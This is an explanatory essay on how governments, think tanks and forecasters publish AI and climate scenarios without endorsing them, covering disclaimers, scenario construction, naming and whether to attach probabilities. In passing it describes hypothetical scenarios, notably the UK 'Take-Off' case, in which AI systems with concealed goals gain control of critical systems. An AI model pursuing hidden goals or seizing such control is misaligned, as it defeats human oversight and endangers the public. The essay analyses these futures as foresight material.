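# Publishing AI scenarios without endorsing them: how it is done and what effect it has

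## What does it mean to publish a scenario without endorsing it?

An AI scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way artificial intelligence could develop, usually with dates, actors and consequences for work, security and politics. Governments, think tanks, forecasters and AI companies publish these scenarios, and most add a disclaimer stating what they do not endorse. For example, the Government Office for Science, the office of the British government's chief scientific adviser, put the sentence "This is not a statement of policy" directly under the title of its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

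Climate researchers published scenarios without endorsing them long before AI researchers did. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a set of greenhouse-gas scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. In the report's summary, the writing team expressed no preference for any scenario, gave none a probability, and warned readers against taking them as policy recommendations. Each of these choices has a different rationale, and a publisher can make one without the others.

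### Scenario, scenario set, forecast, recommendation

Take the idea that AI replaces most office work by 2030. A publisher could put it in any of four forms.

- As a scenario: "In 2028 a large insurer hands its claims department to AI systems and cuts its costs by a third. Competitors follow within a year, then banks and law firms. By the end of 2030 AI does most of the work that office staff did in 2026."
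- As a scenario set: the same story printed beside two others, one in which AI stays too unreliable to work without a human checker, and one in which AI could do the work but liability law and public hostility keep it out of most offices.
- As a forecast: "There is a 20% chance that AI will do more than half of all office tasks in the United States by 31 December 2030."
- As a recommendation: "Governments should let AI take over office work no faster than displaced staff can find other jobs."

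Of the four, only the forecast can be scored against what happens, so a forecaster can be challenged to bet on it. One forecast discussed on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave a 25% chance of it by 2027. A reader offered the forecaster a bet that would win them $3,000 if AGI came by then and lose them $1,000 if it did not. For someone who believes the 25%, that bet breaks even on average (0.25 × 3,000 = 0.75 × 1,000), so the forecaster has no obvious reason to refuse it. Nobody could offer a comparable bet on the insurer story, because whoever tells it as a scenario only asks the reader to suppose it.

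A scenario has to be coherent and plausible. The IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* describes it as one alternative image of how the future can unfold, and says that a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". A scenario set is even further from a forecast, because its contrasting scenarios cover a range of futures. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) produced a set of four for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. Designers usually make the scenarios in a set differ on critical uncertainties, which are factors they judge both very influential and very hard to predict. Planners can then stress-test a policy by checking how it would fare in each scenario.

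Some scenarios are also predictions or recommendations. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that some researchers use the word "scenario" for best-guess projections, which try to describe only the most likely outcome. These are predictive scenarios, which present their authors' guess at what will happen. Prescriptive scenarios use a story to recommend what their authors think should happen.

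*AI 2027* is a prominent example of a predictive AI scenario. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, released it in April 2025. In the narrative, an American company automates its own research and has AI that surpasses all humans by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called it their best guess. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a largely admiring review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, labeled it a "scenario/forecast". In an interview for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo said this kind of narrative complements the usual bounded, numerical forecasting but doesn't replace it.

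Four more terms come up often in this literature. AGI generally means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions differ, as the 90% version above shows. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The mode of a date forecast is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 14% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that AGI will not arrive that year. The median is 2029, because that is the first year in which the cumulative probability passes 50% (20 + 18 + 14 = 52).

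Kokotajlo and his co-authors set their story near the date they thought most likely, but their median estimates were later. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's own median moved a year later during the writing. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the team had filled in many details while thinking each of them unlikely. He recalled a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% for the goals that the story's AI systems develop. Even if a story had ten independent details that were each 80% likely, the chance of all ten coming true would be only about 11%. A writer can therefore honestly call a scenario their best single guess and still believe that it will turn out wrong.

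### Likely, desirable, official

A publisher can decline to claim that a scenario is likely, that it is desirable, or that it represents the institution's view. These claims are logically independent. People can expect an outcome they dread or hope for one they think unlikely, and an official may have firm opinions about both likelihood and desirability without the authority to commit a government to them. Three documents from 2025 and 2026 show that publishers can decline to make one of these claims without declining the others.

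Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted the first kind of endorsement and rejected the second. They wrote that their goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, they said they hoped that what they depicted would not happen.

Fifteen months later the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, took the opposite approach in *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published on 9 July 2026. It describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, present it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) accordingly treated it as a policy proposal. *AI 2040* is still partly a prediction, because its authors predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan,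 though they do not expect governments to do so.

On 15 June 2026, the Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for 2030 without endorsing any of them. It built them by combining six critical uncertainties, and they range from one in which AI progress slows to one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything. The office describes the scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty and says that estimating their likelihood is outside its scope. It leaves UK policy out of all five so that departments can test policies against them.

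| Document | Offered as likely? | Offered as desirable? | Offered as the publisher's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Yes, as a best guess | No | Yes, the authors' own |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) | No for the plan's adoption; yes for its effects once adopted | Yes | Yes, the authors' own |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) | No; likelihoods out of scope | No | No; "not a statement of policy" |

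A "no" in this table can mean either that the publisher rejects a claim or that it doesn't make the claim. Plan A denies that its story is the most probable future. The Government Office for Science doesn't predict Take-Off, its fastest scenario, but doesn't call it improbable either, so a reader who took "not a prediction" to mean "this won't happen" would be misreading it. The column on desirability has the same ambiguity. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped their story would not come true, while the British office just didn't put forward any of its five futures as a goal.

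There is little question whether a small group's signed work represents its official view, but the question arises as soon as someone close to the group speaks alone. Alexander wrote parts of both AI Futures Project scenarios. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he praised the plan warmly, then added that the post was only his opinion and that the project had not officially endorsed it. With this disclaimer, he was declining only to speak for the project.

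### Why publishers disclaim

The reason publishers give most often is deep uncertainty. The Government Office for Science uses the term for situations in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve them. The IPCC's *Scenarios* applies the same reasoning to the coming century. It says that no method can predict the long-range global future, so nobody can rigorously assign probabilities to the underlying assumptions, and policymakers need several baselines rather than one.

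Deep uncertainty is a good reason to withhold an estimate, but it does not force anyone to. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept most of the premise. They called their task impossible and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war, but they predicted anyway because concrete public claims let people check years later who was right. Writing out the whole story also made them notice questions and connections they had missed. The disagreement is therefore about how useful a shaky estimate is. One side can object that an estimate gives false precision, and the other that a publisher who offers none cannot be held accountable. Deep uncertainty can justify refusing to call a scenario likely, but it does not explain why a publisher would decline to say which future it wants.

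One reason to publish a scenario without endorsing it is to protect the institution. In one of the British scenarios, Transformation Economy, AI displaces large proportions of cognitive workers by 2030, profits flow mostly overseas and the country grows more dependent on the United States. In another, Take-Off, AI systems with concealed goals hold significant control over critical systems. If the government presented either as its expectation, it would make news about unemployment and about its closest ally, so officials could hardly write these scenarios without a notice separating them from policy. That motive is an inference from the scenarios' content, but Alexander states it outright on Astral Codex Ten. He explained that the team left him off Plan A's author list partly because he had written less of it, and partly to give him more latitude to discuss it "with less PR blowback".

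Some publishers also fear steering their readers. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* cautioned against constructing a central, "best-estimate" scenario from the set, and recommended using the scenarios as they were. A planner who takes only the middle of the range turns the set back into a single forecast, which the writing team never issued. Kokotajlo and colleagues worried instead about self-fulfilling prophecies, forecasts that come true because people act on them. They wrote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating one, but that they themselves "emphatically" were not doing this.

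Finally, a publisher that takes no side leaves room for others to argue. The IPCC writing team reported that it had no preference among its scenarios and no judgement on their probability, but that individuals and interest groups reacting to the drafts clearly had such judgements. It hoped this would lead to an open discussion among policymakers. People who make predictions can also want debate. Kokotajlo and colleagues took a position, invited people to challenge it, and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

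### What a disclaimer leaves in place

A publisher chooses which futures to show, whatever notice it attaches. That choice involves likelihood, because the usual definition of a scenario requires it to be plausible, and leaving a future out as implausible means judging that it has a low probability. Even a publisher that doesn't rank its scenarios has therefore judged which futures are plausible enough to include.

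The IPCC team acknowledged that any scenario includes subjective elements. It also recorded that its set excluded outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios in the literature, so a reader who planned only against that set would not have planned for disasters.

The British set also has a boundary, at the slow end. The Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on capability, and explains that even a score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than today's systems. No scenario has progress stopping in 2026. The OECD describes its own scenarios as running from stalled to accelerated development, in a notice of the paper by Hobbs and colleagues printed with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The British boundary may well be better supported, given how fast AI has improved, but it is still a claim about what will happen. Right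 after "They are not predictions", the British foreword states that it is "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030", which fits awkwardly with Slow Burn, the scenario in which AI adds little to economic growth and displaces few workers.

Trying to balance a set of scenarios involves the same kind of judgement. The office added a scenario called Augmented Growth to its 2026 set, in which labour markets adapt and the economy booms, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. To do this, it had to decide that the earlier picture was unbalanced and by how much. The office also hopes the whole set will become a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. If it does, officials in every department will start from five futures that the government has not adopted as policy, and someone will have to argue for any other future before it is discussed.

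Authors also choose what to leave out of a single scenario. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project moved its account of how humanity would divide the galaxies from the main text of Plan A to an epilogue and a supplement because the team worried Washington policymakers would find it too strange.

A disclaimer takes up only a line or a footnote, and the story takes up the rest. In Reboot's *the future is constructed not predicted*, a published conversation about AI 2027, one contributor asked why Kokotajlo and colleagues framed their future as practically inevitable, buried the hope that it would not happen in a footnote, and did not point to the places where people could still change the outcome. This criticism is partly unfair, because AI 2027 also has a second, more hopeful ending. But the participants also concluded that predicting the future affects it, which applies to any publisher,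 even one that writes careful disclaimers.

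## How do institutions keep a scenario set from looking like their official view?

A notice does little on its own, so institutions also try to keep their views out of the scenarios themselves when they select futures, name them and decide what may happen in them. The UK Government Office for Science is the best example because it has explained its method twice, for a set it developed in 2023 and for the successor it published in June 2026.

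### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) describes how the team built the original set. The team drew up a list of 27 uncertain factors from desk research and expert workshops, then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people and businesses use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each uncertainty, the team set two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Capability, for instance, ranged from gradual improvement under human oversight to an early AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals. Combining these outcomes gives 32 possible futures.

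The team cut down the 32 futures with morphological analysis, a method for working out which values of several variables can occur together. It compared each outcome with every other and struck out combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Ruling out low capability with high use, for example, would have removed eight futures, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. The actual exercise left thirteen. Experts then voted on these to help pick five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", and the team wrote the five up as full narratives, restoring the detail that the two-way split had removed.

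For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science left the uncertainties largely unchanged but separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each of six uncertainties. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, but the team based the new scenarios on the old ones. It rewrote them all, merged two, added one, and listed the closest predecessor of each in an annex.

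| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but struggles with open-ended work, and legal, social and safety concerns limit what people let it do. Open Frontier has equally capable AI, but open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have almost caught up with the closed ones. As a result, many companies and countries compete, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, AI could do most of a remote worker's job, but people keep control of most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation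 Economy, firms use much the same technology to replace staff, which pushes British unemployment to recession-era levels. In Take-Off, an arms race between the United States and China leads people to dismiss safety concerns, which allows the AI with concealed goals to get control of critical systems.

### Seven safeguards

The policy notice is the most visible safeguard. The Government Office for Science repeats "This is not a statement of government policy" on page after page of the PDF, so a single page copied into an email still carries it. Without the notice, readers could easily believe that ministers had adopted one of these futures or accepted its consequences, because the report lists thirteen government bodies that took part in the scenario workshops, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence. A second notice states that the report's views are not necessarily those of the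 outside experts who advised on the work or reviewed it, such as Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, or of their employers.

The words "not predictions" are meant to prevent a different mistake, thinking that the Government Office for Science expects what it describes. The office wanted scenarios that would challenge policymakers and sometimes make them uncomfortable, so it chose futures that depart from what officials regard as business as usual. Readers who took these scenarios as forecasts would think the British government is much more pessimistic than it is. The 2026 report reinforces the disclaimer by not assessing how likely the scenarios are, a choice that has both critics and defenders.

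The Government Office for Science writes its scenarios "policy off", meaning that they leave out any response from the British government. This keeps readers from searching them for hints of what ministers intend. It also keeps the set usable for stress tests, since a department can't learn much about a proposed retraining scheme from a scenario in which the government already runs one. But the office itself calls it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030, so the scenarios all rest on a premise it rejects. Each describes what could happen if the government did not act, and a reader who misses that condition will think it shows how the government would respond to rising unemployment.

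The office applied this rule strictly in 2023. Most of the experts it consulted thought that a good outcome would need policy intervention, so it left out every scenario that was largely benign. It described a positive AI future in a separate part of the report, illustrated with AI-generated pictures of a trade centre, a classroom and a high-tech living room. This let the office say what it hoped for without presenting any of the five scenarios as its preference.

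The rule is harder to keep when a scenario goes well. In Augmented Growth, American allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed international safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so a British government must have agreed to those standards. The same scenario gives citizens transformed public services, which in Britain would also take government decisions. Neither detail is a policy announcement, but the scenario is little help to a department that wants to test whether Britain should push for international standards, because it assumes Britain has already agreed to them.

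The Government Office for Science also tells readers that the five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, which discourages them from expecting one to come true and the other four to be wrong. The wording varies. In the foreword the future "may involve" elements of all the scenarios, in the closing chapter it is "likely" to combine several, and in the list of principles it "will" include elements from each. The last version is a prediction, and it can't be fully true, since the best AI of 2030 cannot score both 1 and 5 on capability. On a generous reading, it means that features such as public hostility or cyberattacks could appear in any mixture, but then hardly any outcome could contradict it.

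Balancing good and bad outcomes keeps the publisher from looking as if it is promoting AI or campaigning against it. *The Futures Toolkit*, the office's general futures manual, tells officials to avoid overly utopian or dystopian perspectives because most futures will have both appealing and disturbing features. The 2023 set, prepared quickly for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, leaned towards the disturbing. None of its scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 on global cooperation. Augmented Growth, which the office added for balance, scores 5. The office also mixes good and bad within individual scenarios. Workers in Augmented Growth struggle when their AI fails, and Take-Off combines hidden dangers with growth at the level of the post-war boom.

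Names matter because people repeat them without the text that qualifies them. The office's *Scenarios: Facilitation Worksheet*, a script for running workshops, tells organisers to "take care not to bias the names". The 2023 names, which included AI Disappoints, AI "Wild West" and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, fell short of that advice. AI Disappoints reflected the view of investors, who are disappointed in that scenario, but workers who kept their jobs might see it differently. Slow Burn, Open Frontier and Take-Off replaced these names. The new names are calmer but still carry associations. Augmented Growth sounds desirable, and Take-Off sounds positive even though it describes a future in which AI could cause severe harm.

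The last safeguard is to put more than one scenario in the middle of the set. If a publisher offers a slow, a medium and a fast future, many readers will take the medium one as the real forecast and the other two as its margin of error. The British set has five scenarios, which the Government Office for Science sorts into three groups according to whether AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off "based on current trends". The middle group looks like the default because it assumes that present trends continue, so the office put two very different scenarios there. An official who assumes that progress will continue still has to choose between a boom with stable employment and an economy in which only half of the workers displaced by AI find new jobs. This stops readers from settling on one middle scenario, though they can still settle on the middle level of capability. The British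 health department went further when it adapted the set, taking high capability as given and dropping both slow scenarios.

### Three other ways to do it

The Government Office for Science published its scenarios under its own name, with a foreword by the government's chief scientific adviser, so it needs many safeguards. The OECD relies more on authorship, attributing the views in its paper on AI trajectories to 2030 to Hobbs and colleagues. The paper's four scenarios are ordered by speed of progress, with no single middle one for readers to take as the official view. But the attribution to individuals is easily lost, for example when someone calls them "the OECD scenarios".

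Canada's approach relies on scenarios that could all come true together, so readers don't have to ask which is the most likely, and none is a middle case between the others. The four scenarios in *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight organisation, Policy Horizons Canada, differ mainly in the part of life they cover. "AI everywhere all at once" describes daily life under constant data collection, and "Wired for connection" describes people who let AI agents manage their friendships and romances. In "Algorithms in the shadows", institutions rely on faulty AI and nobody can get a mistake fixed, while "Automation's ripples and riptides" follows the disruption of work.

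The organisation has not always worked this way. In training notes on its scenario method, Policy Horizons Canada (2018) said that it generally uses four archetypes, including "muddling through", in which people cope with change or react to it. Readers could easily take a scenario of that type as the default, because most people expect governments to muddle through. None of the four AI scenarios fills this role. However, AI is widespread in all four, so a planner can't use the set to test a policy against a world in which the technology fails to catch on.

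Policy Horizons Canada also includes reminders in its scenarios that they are fiction. It illustrates them with comics and mock documents. In one letter, dated January 2035, an insurer apologises to a customer for overcharging him through a discriminatory AI system. The customer lives on Fantasy Street, and the insurer's privacy officer is called Mariana de la Fiction. A sign warning hikers not to trust AI about bears has the logo of the Fictoria Parks Department. Someone who saw one of these items without the report's statement that the scenarios are "not predictions or forecasts" would still have a fair chance of realising that it is invented.

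The report also says that it gives no specific policy guidance, although it has a long section headed "Policy implications". The two conflict less than they seem to, because the entries in that section describe possible consequences, such as privacy becoming a luxury that many people can't afford, and don't recommend what ministers should do about them. Nearly all the entries use "could" or "may".

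The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has no government policy to protect, but it wants policymakers with differing views to use its work. In April 2025 it finished *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each. Its staff started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, sign a binding agreement to restrict dangerous models. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. The staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten families, and decided in internal discussions which scenarios were "must-have". Around 20 outside experts then commented on the drafts.

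Giving a scenario two endings makes it harder to read as inevitable. In the first draft of the Centre for Future Generations' Arms Race scenario, competition between the United States and China led to acute conflict. Some of the experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so the Centre included both endings. A policymaker who accepts the premise of an arms race therefore still has to think about how it might end.

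The Centre also kept people with direct industry affiliations out of its expert group to keep the work independent of commercial interests. The British office instead consulted people at Google DeepMind and IBM. As a result, the Centre did without the people who know most about unreleased systems, while the British office took advice from people whose employers would gain or lose from the policies its scenarios are meant to test.

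The publishers drew on some of the same people. Hamish Hobbs, lead author of the OECD paper, advised on the British set and contributed to the Centre's, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The experts who contributed to the Centre's set also included Dexter Docherty, another author of the OECD paper, and the AI 2027 authors Kokotajlo and Lifland. Such overlap is normal in a small field and probably improved the drafts. But any agreement between the sets is weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected teams had reached the same conclusion.

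### Where the publisher's view shows through

In the 2023 expert vote, the Government Office for Science asked its experts to look for diversity and interest, not likelihood. Holding a vote means that no official can simply pick the futures that suit the government. This vote was still a judgement about which futures deserve officials' attention, and it removed eight combinations that had passed the consistency check.

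The choice of scenarios can also imply something the report never states. In the 2023 set, the two scenarios with the most open access to AI score 1 and 2 on safety, and the three with the most restricted access score 4 or 5. Anyone comparing the five would conclude that open AI is dangerous, though elsewhere in the report the office lists benefits of open models, including faster innovation and more people looking for faults. The 2026 set weakens the pattern, because its Take-Off scenario combines restricted access with the lowest possible score on security.

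The Centre for Future Generations left out of its scenarios any future in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse. It says it did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and because it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. That is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for a risk exercise, and the Centre deserves credit for disclosing it. But a legislator who reads the scenarios without the methodology while deciding whether to restrict open-weight models will find only cases in which their spread leads to large-scale misuse.

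The British report implies an official view mostly in its summary. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate likelihoods, but then lists what it expects among its key findings. Global competition "is expected to continue", the market for the most advanced AI is expected to stay highly concentrated, and AI is expected to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. There are smaller signs elsewhere. The one-line summary of Slow Burn has AI causing "less disruption than expected", which implies an earlier expectation of more. In the annex explaining the changes since 2023, the Office justifies the new version of AI Disappoints on the grounds that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", which is an estimate of likelihood without a number.

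The office anticipated this objection and asks readers not to interpret the findings as predictions, saying that they reflect structural features that shape outcomes across many futures. Any publisher of a scenario set could use the underlying defence that a finding that holds in every scenario does not favour any one of them. AI becomes more capable in all five British scenarios, so telling readers that it will become more capable does not make any of the five seem more likely than the others.

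That is a good defence against the charge of taking sides between scenarios, but a weak one against the charge of predicting. If something happens in every scenario, the publisher implies that a future without it is implausible, which is a more confident forecast than any single scenario. The office's 2023 report was more open about this. A passage on "drivers of change with more certainty" listed continued improvement and a small number of leading companies as background assumptions in all five scenarios, so readers could see which parts were forecasts and disagree with them.

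The defence does not work for findings that are missing from some scenarios. The Government Office for Science says only that its themes recur "across most or all futures", and market concentration does not recur in all of them. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the leading edge, and the scenario scores 5 out of 5 on distribution. Anyone who accepts that the market will probably stay concentrated therefore has a reason to think Open Frontier improbable, so the report has in effect ranked it below the other scenarios.

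The office's team chose its scenarios to contrast with one another, so the number in which something happens doesn't show how likely it is. Two of the five British scenarios have slow AI progress and one has a take-off, but this doesn't mean that a slowdown is twice as likely as a take-off. The office also writes that commercial and security pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures". That sounds like a statement about the odds, but it only describes how many of the chosen scenarios include rapid adoption.

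Some findings come close to recommendations, such as the finding that AI could cause serious or even existential harm "without government intervention". The scenarios can't show whether intervention would reduce that harm, because none of them includes intervention by the British government. Better support comes from the experts, most of whom told the Government Office for Science in 2023 that intervention would be necessary. That year the office also listed stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" area, meaning one in which action looks worthwhile whichever future arrives. It reasoned that problems in all the scenarios are harder to manage when countries respond separately. That is plausible, but no scenario had strong cooperation, so the set could not show how much cooperation would help or what drawbacks it would have.

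At least one outside organisation read the 2023 set as advice. Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, an entry in a database of digital policy developments, describes the report as including recommendations on dedicated governance structures. A Digital Policy Alert entry on competition calls the scenarios "guidelines for policymakers" and reports that policymakers should consider rules on how dominant technology firms behave. The office does warn in its key findings that a few companies could hold "a huge amount of power", but it does not call for such rules. Digital Policy Alert had to put a document that was not policy into a policy category, and in doing so it turned a warning into a recommendation. Outside coverage can also preserve the framing. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*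 (2026), which covered the newer set for civil servants, stated the scenarios' purpose in its headline.

Numbers added to make scenarios easier to compare can also suggest, more subtly, which one an institution thinks most likely. The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving likelihoods, but it did estimate each scenario's future scores on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI does machine-learning research, on which 0 is the starting solution and 1 a strong reference solution. Its fastest scenario, also called Take-off, reaches 1.21 by the end of 2025, which the Centre notes was also the median prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One benchmark in one year is a thin basis for judging a whole scenario, but a reader who notices the match could easily treat Take-off as the default.

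The Centre's press release was much blunter. It announced that a business-as-usual future is impossible, which amounts to giving that future a probability of zero. This conflicts with the decision to leave likelihoods out, because a journalist who read only the press release would learn what the Centre thinks will not happen before learning that the scenarios are not predictions. The announcement is arguably consistent with the scenarios themselves, since even the slowest, The Plateau, is not business as usual. In one of its endings, a very large training run disappoints in 2027 and progress stalls in 2028 because nobody trains new large models, but by then AI has already changed a good deal.

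## Should a scenario set come with probabilities?

The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations both deliberately chose not to estimate how likely their AI scenarios are. But a reader who has to commit money based on the scenarios may reasonably want those estimates. Climate researchers have argued since 2000 about whether to give probabilities, and their scenarios are now old enough to show what readers do without probabilities.

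### The case against odds

Critics of probabilities object mainly that experts would be making the numbers up. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* contrasts systems that researchers understand well enough to predict, many of them physical, with systems that are poorly understood and on which there is too little information to make predictions. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) define deep uncertainty more exactly, as a situation in which decision makers don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. AI arguably meets all three conditions, since experts disagree about what drives progress, about the chance of a slowdown and about whether rapid automation would be good.

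An informed guess can still be better than none, but Lempert and colleagues also argue that officials will find expert odds most credible when the odds fit their existing values and priorities. If that is right, publishing a panel's odds would not settle a disagreement about AI between a finance ministry and a labour ministry, because each would look for a panel that agreed with it.

Another worry is that readers would plan only for the most likely future. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, give the example of coastal flood defences, which take years to prepare and can last more than half a century. An engineer who designed a sea wall for the most likely sea level could face expensive alterations later. Although this is a good argument against planning for one future, it is a weak argument against publishing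 odds. If officials learned that Take-Off, the most dangerous British scenario, had a 10% chance, they would have a strong reason to prepare for it, and they can't learn those odds from a report without numbers.

The objection that the outcome depends on choices not yet made is harder to answer. A government that reads about mass unemployment may act to prevent it, which would make the estimate out of date. Forecasters usually deal with this by making their odds conditional on a policy. The British scenarios need such a condition more than most because they leave out any response from the British government, so the chance that one of them comes true exactly as written is close to zero. A department would want to know how likely each scenario is if Britain does nothing, and the publisher would have to state that condition next to every number.

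Climate scientists already publish conditional odds of this kind. *On the death of RCP8.5*, a May 2026 commentary by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, reports 841 runs of a simple climate model for a scenario in which emissions roughly follow current policies. The median is 2.8°C of warming by 2100, nine runs in ten fall between 2.1°C and 3.7°C, and about 2% reach 4°C or more. These figures show how the climate would respond to those emissions, but not how likely the world is to follow that emissions path, which depends on politics.

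### What readers do without them

In 2001, soon after the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities, the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in Nature that policymakers need to know how likely a dangerous outcome is before they can decide what to do about it. He added that if experts didn't estimate this, less qualified people would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, but the future happens only once and each development depends on earlier ones. They thought that putting odds on the future of society would only make opinions look like knowledge.

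Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that nobody can observe how often a given future occurs, but people put odds on one-off events all the time. Schneider's prediction about readers was also already coming true. Climate modellers needed a weight for each emissions scenario to estimate the chance of different amounts of warming, and in 2001 one team assumed that 35 scenarios were equally likely.

If every scenario gets equal weight, the probability of each kind of outcome depends on how many scenarios of that kind the publisher wrote, so equal weights are not neutral. According to the IPCC, thirteen of its 40 scenarios explored variations in energy technology. A reader who weighted all 40 equally would give those variations almost a third of the total probability, only because modellers had found them worth exploring. In the British AI set, dropping the Augmented Growth scenario would raise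 the equal-weight chance of a slowdown from 40% to 50%, though nothing about AI would have changed.

By 2008, critics were arguing that scenarios without probabilities could make readers overconfident. Long-range energy projections had a record of overconfidence, and most people find a storyline more probable as it gains detail. A detailed storyline also makes it harder for readers to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. A set of scenarios intended to broaden people's view of the future could therefore narrow it. The critics proposed building projections around the needs of particular decision makers.

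Some users need probabilities, so if the publisher of a scenario set doesn't give them, someone else may have to. Banks and their supervisors, for example, run "value at risk" tests, which estimate the loss that an investor has only a small, stated chance of exceeding. For such tests, Venmans and Carr (2022) estimated the probabilities of different temperatures in 2030, 2050 and 2100. They drew on expert surveys, the falling cost of technologies and the limits of fossil fuel supply, and concluded that emissions far above those under current policies, or far below those under current pledges, were relatively unlikely. *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025) takes on the same task.

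### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers later replaced the scenarios of 2000 with four Representative Concentration Pathways, each named after its heating effect in watts per square metre. In the highest, RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold by 2100. Researchers chose it to represent the high end of the baseline scenarios, which assumed no further effort against climate change. Hausfather and colleagues explain that it came from around the 90th percentile of the baselines then available, and other baselines had much lower emissions.

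Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future the world would get if governments did nothing more. Hausfather and colleagues partly attribute this to a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who develop the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Earlier, according to a 2022 history of IPCC scenarios, researchers had often used one high-emission scenario from the 1992 set as their baseline, despite explicit advice to use the whole range.

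Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, asked researchers to stop treating the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. It looked less plausible every year because clean energy had become cheaper and coal use had stopped growing. Using RCP8.5 as a well-known example, they repeated Schneider's argument that experts should assign best-estimate probabilities to emissions scenarios, since users would otherwise do it themselves.

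Some replies accepted the criticism but not the remedy. Lawrence and colleagues agreed that RCP8.5 was not among the most likely scenarios and that the IPCC should also consider lower ones. They rejected a single set of probabilities because it could give decision makers false certainty. Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't think this would achieve much.

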